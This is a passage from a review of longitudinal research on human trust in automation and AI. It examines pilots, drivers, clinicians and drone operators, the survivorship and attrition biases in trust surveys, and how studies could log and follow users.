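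These curves illustrate the third model but could hardly have refuted it. If a pilot takes over just before touchdown, he might recall that his trust stayed at 0.7 while the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8, or that the threshold stayed at 0.5 while his trust fell to 0.4. Both accounts fit the model, and because he draws the curves after taking over, he is unlikely to draw any that contradict it. Researchers could test the model by asking him for both numbers before each phase of flight and then checking whether he took over when the model predicted he would.

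The threshold can also reflect motives that have little to do with trust. Test pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. Wang and colleagues represent this impatience as a rise in the trust threshold, but a pilot can find a machine too slow without doubting that it is safe.

In some tests, the aircraft had to make rapid, rollercoaster-like movements so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software flew it, although they knew that the software had finer control. A model in which trust depends only on believed ability would not predict this. It suggests that a feeling of control matters too, though the evidence comes from two pilots.

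The data span three years, but the published curves cover sample sequences within single phases of flight, so they show how trust might change over minutes rather than years. The curves are still useful for planning longer studies. If researchers questioned pilots just after landing in January and during a calm cruise in June, trust might seem to have grown over six months when only the phase of flight had changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust afterwards and that models of this kind cannot yet make detailed quantitative predictions.

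Two newer studies of pilots do not show how trust develops over months. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for directing pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres in which software only appeared to be flying the aircraft. Pilots' trust and task performance rose and their workload fell, but higher trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the software too little before. Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, reports a small survey in which pilots' willingness to fly near uncrewed aircraft did not depend significantly on how those aircraft were controlled.

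### Drivers, clinicians and people who use AI at work

In Beggiato and colleagues' two-month study of adaptive cruise control, which Walker and colleagues describe, all 15 drivers completed all ten drives. Sceptics dropping out therefore cannot explain why average trust rose before it levelled off, which is an advantage over the pilot surveys.

A level curve does not show that these drivers were calibrated. They had read about the system's limits in the owner's manual, but limits they never met on the road dropped out of their understanding of the system. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met rather than by time or distance. Suppose a dangerous limitation occurs on one drive in 200. A driver has about a 5% chance of meeting it in ten drives, so we would expect fewer than one driver in a group of 15 to meet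 it. The rest might be confident and consistent in their trust but wrong about what the system can do.

In medicine, researchers have often studied the machine and the clinician separately. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, point out that computer scientists tend to assess actual trustworthiness while human-factors researchers assess perceived trustworthiness, so their results for the same task are hard to compare. Their review traces thirty years of research but does not follow a group of clinicians over time. It describes miscalibration in both directions, with clinicians overriding many medication warnings but relying too heavily on software that reads X-rays and other scans.

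Hospitals could log overrides of warnings for years, but an override rate, like an acceptance rate, does not measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong. To measure that, someone has to judge afterwards whether each warning in at least a random sample was right.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its imperfections. This could be good calibration, since an imperfect system can still deserve more trust than new users give it.

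*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found that they rated AI as more reliable over time. It interprets the changes in their views as a "context-sensitive calibration". But the samples appear to be small and to differ between waves. The share who considered using AI for an academic thesis to be cheating went from 66.7% to 38.9%, then to 69.6%. The smallest samples that fit all the percentages reported for these waves have 21, 18 and 23 people. If those were the actual numbers of respondents, at least five people in the third wave had not answered in the second, and some of the swing may reflect a change in respondents rather than in their views.

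*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students, points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform, rather than AI agents that act on a person's behalf. When an agent sends an email, the user has to judge whether it should have sent one at all, as well as whether the text was correct. A long-term study that logged only the agent's factual errors would miss some of the actions most likely to damage trust.

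### A rise in trust that nobody experienced

Suppose 100 operators start working with a drone whose labels are right 70% of the time. Researchers ask each operator in the first month and again in the sixth how many of the drone's next 100 labels will be right. Eighty operators expect 70. The other twenty expect 20, and they soon stop using the drone.

| | People | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
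| Kept using the drone | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Stopped | 20 | 20 | Not asked |
| Average of those asked | | 60 | 70 |

Average trust rises from 60 to 70 although no operator's answer has changed. The new average equals the drone's accuracy, so a researcher could report that experience had removed 10 points of undertrust. Even if the remaining operators had lost 5 points of trust, the average would still have risen, to 65.

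Comparing the eighty remaining operators' answers with their earlier ones would show no change, but the trust of the twenty who left would still be unknown. Their trust in the sixth month could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for all 100 operators could be between 56 and 76. If researchers traced ten of the leavers and found that they still expected 20, the range would narrow to between 58 and 68. Researchers can sometimes correct for departures statistically by giving extra weight to remaining users who resemble those who left, but no such users remain here.

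The same problem could affect the Auto-GCAS results. The number of pilots surveyed fell by 46% over the three years, and Lyons does not say whether the same pilots answered each time. If the surveys followed one group, and the 65 pilots who dropped out had all come to distrust the system, the 77 who remained, all of whom appeared to trust it, would be only 54% of that group. That assumption is extreme, because pilots move to other posts for many reasons. If each survey reached different pilots, newcomers who had trained with the system may have replaced older sceptics, which would also raise average trust even if no individual pilot's trust had changed.

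Pilots can also stop using a system without leaving their unit. Lyons reports that in the first year some units switched Auto-GCAS off for certain flights. In a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found that those who considered the system more useful also used it more. If sceptical pilots fly with it less, they have fewer chances to see it work, and any sample of its users will underrepresent them.

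### What to log and whom to follow

The first safeguard is to recruit, before the system arrives, everyone who is due to receive it. Researchers should give each person a code that links their answers over time, and report people who join later as a separate group. If people stop using the system, researchers should still contact them on the same dates as everyone else and ask why they stopped. An operator may have moved to another job or given up on the drone after a bad week.

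A useful log for the drone would record the software version, every label, whether the operator opened the photograph, and when she switched the drone off. An independent analyst should check a random sample of labels, including ones the operator accepted without opening the photograph, to track the drone's real accuracy. Otherwise the only known errors will be those somebody happened to notice.

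Researchers should also periodically test the operator without the drone. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* raises the possibility that long use of a capable AI weakens people's own judgement. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time by herself and a drone is right 75% of the time. Following the drone whenever they disagree is a mistake. If a year of doing so reduces her own accuracy to 70%, following it becomes the better choice. Her reliance would then seem more appropriate only because she had become worse at the job.

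Even with good records, the effect of failures on trust is hard to isolate because failures do not happen at random. Pilots who fly low over mountains are likely to see more activations, and they also have more reason to value a system that prevents crashes into the ground. Researchers could not ethically assign real crashes, but an air force could randomly choose which units receive a software fix in March and which in September. If trust rose between those dates only in the units that received the fix in March, the fix would be the likely cause.

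New programmes could build this in from the start. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October 2026 flight in which a fighter pilot gave broad instructions to an uncrewed jet and left its software to work out the manoeuvres. The US Air Force wants 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and plans to use the flight's data to guide software development. Trust ratings collected from now on would have a baseline, which the flight-test study in Canada lacked.

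Accident records also need careful interpretation. ASASI's slides on distrust include a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, and raise the question of why the crew was reluctant to use automation. Such cases show the harm undertrust can do, which no laboratory can reproduce. But investigators examine the flights that crash, and without a count of the safe flights on which crews also left the automation off, they cannot tell how much that choice added to the risk.

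### Where field and laboratory results agree or clash

Lyons names performance as the main driver of pilots' trust in the second year, and laboratory experiments also find that trust responds to a machine's reliability. The levelling off of drivers' trust also fits the Beta model, in which each new success affects trust less as experience accumulates. But many other models would predict the same curve for a driver who meets nothing new.

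The evidence on explaining faults is harder to reconcile. According to Lyons, technical information about the causes of early errors was important to F-16 pilots. But when Kox and colleagues had a simulated drone apologise and blame a faulty camera, they found no significant benefit among military participants. One possible reason for the difference is that pilots can ask engineers whether a fault was real and has been fixed, while Kox's participants had only the drone's explanation.

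The clearest disagreement between studies is over whether distrust of one machine spreads to others. In the four-drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, people who knew that one drone was faulty also trusted the reliable ones less. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots kept their trust in reliable drones despite an unreliable one in the group. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no significant difference. Experience with real aircraft may have taught the pilots to judge each machine separately, but the two experiments also used different tasks and drones. Giving pilots and students the same four-drone task would test these explanations.
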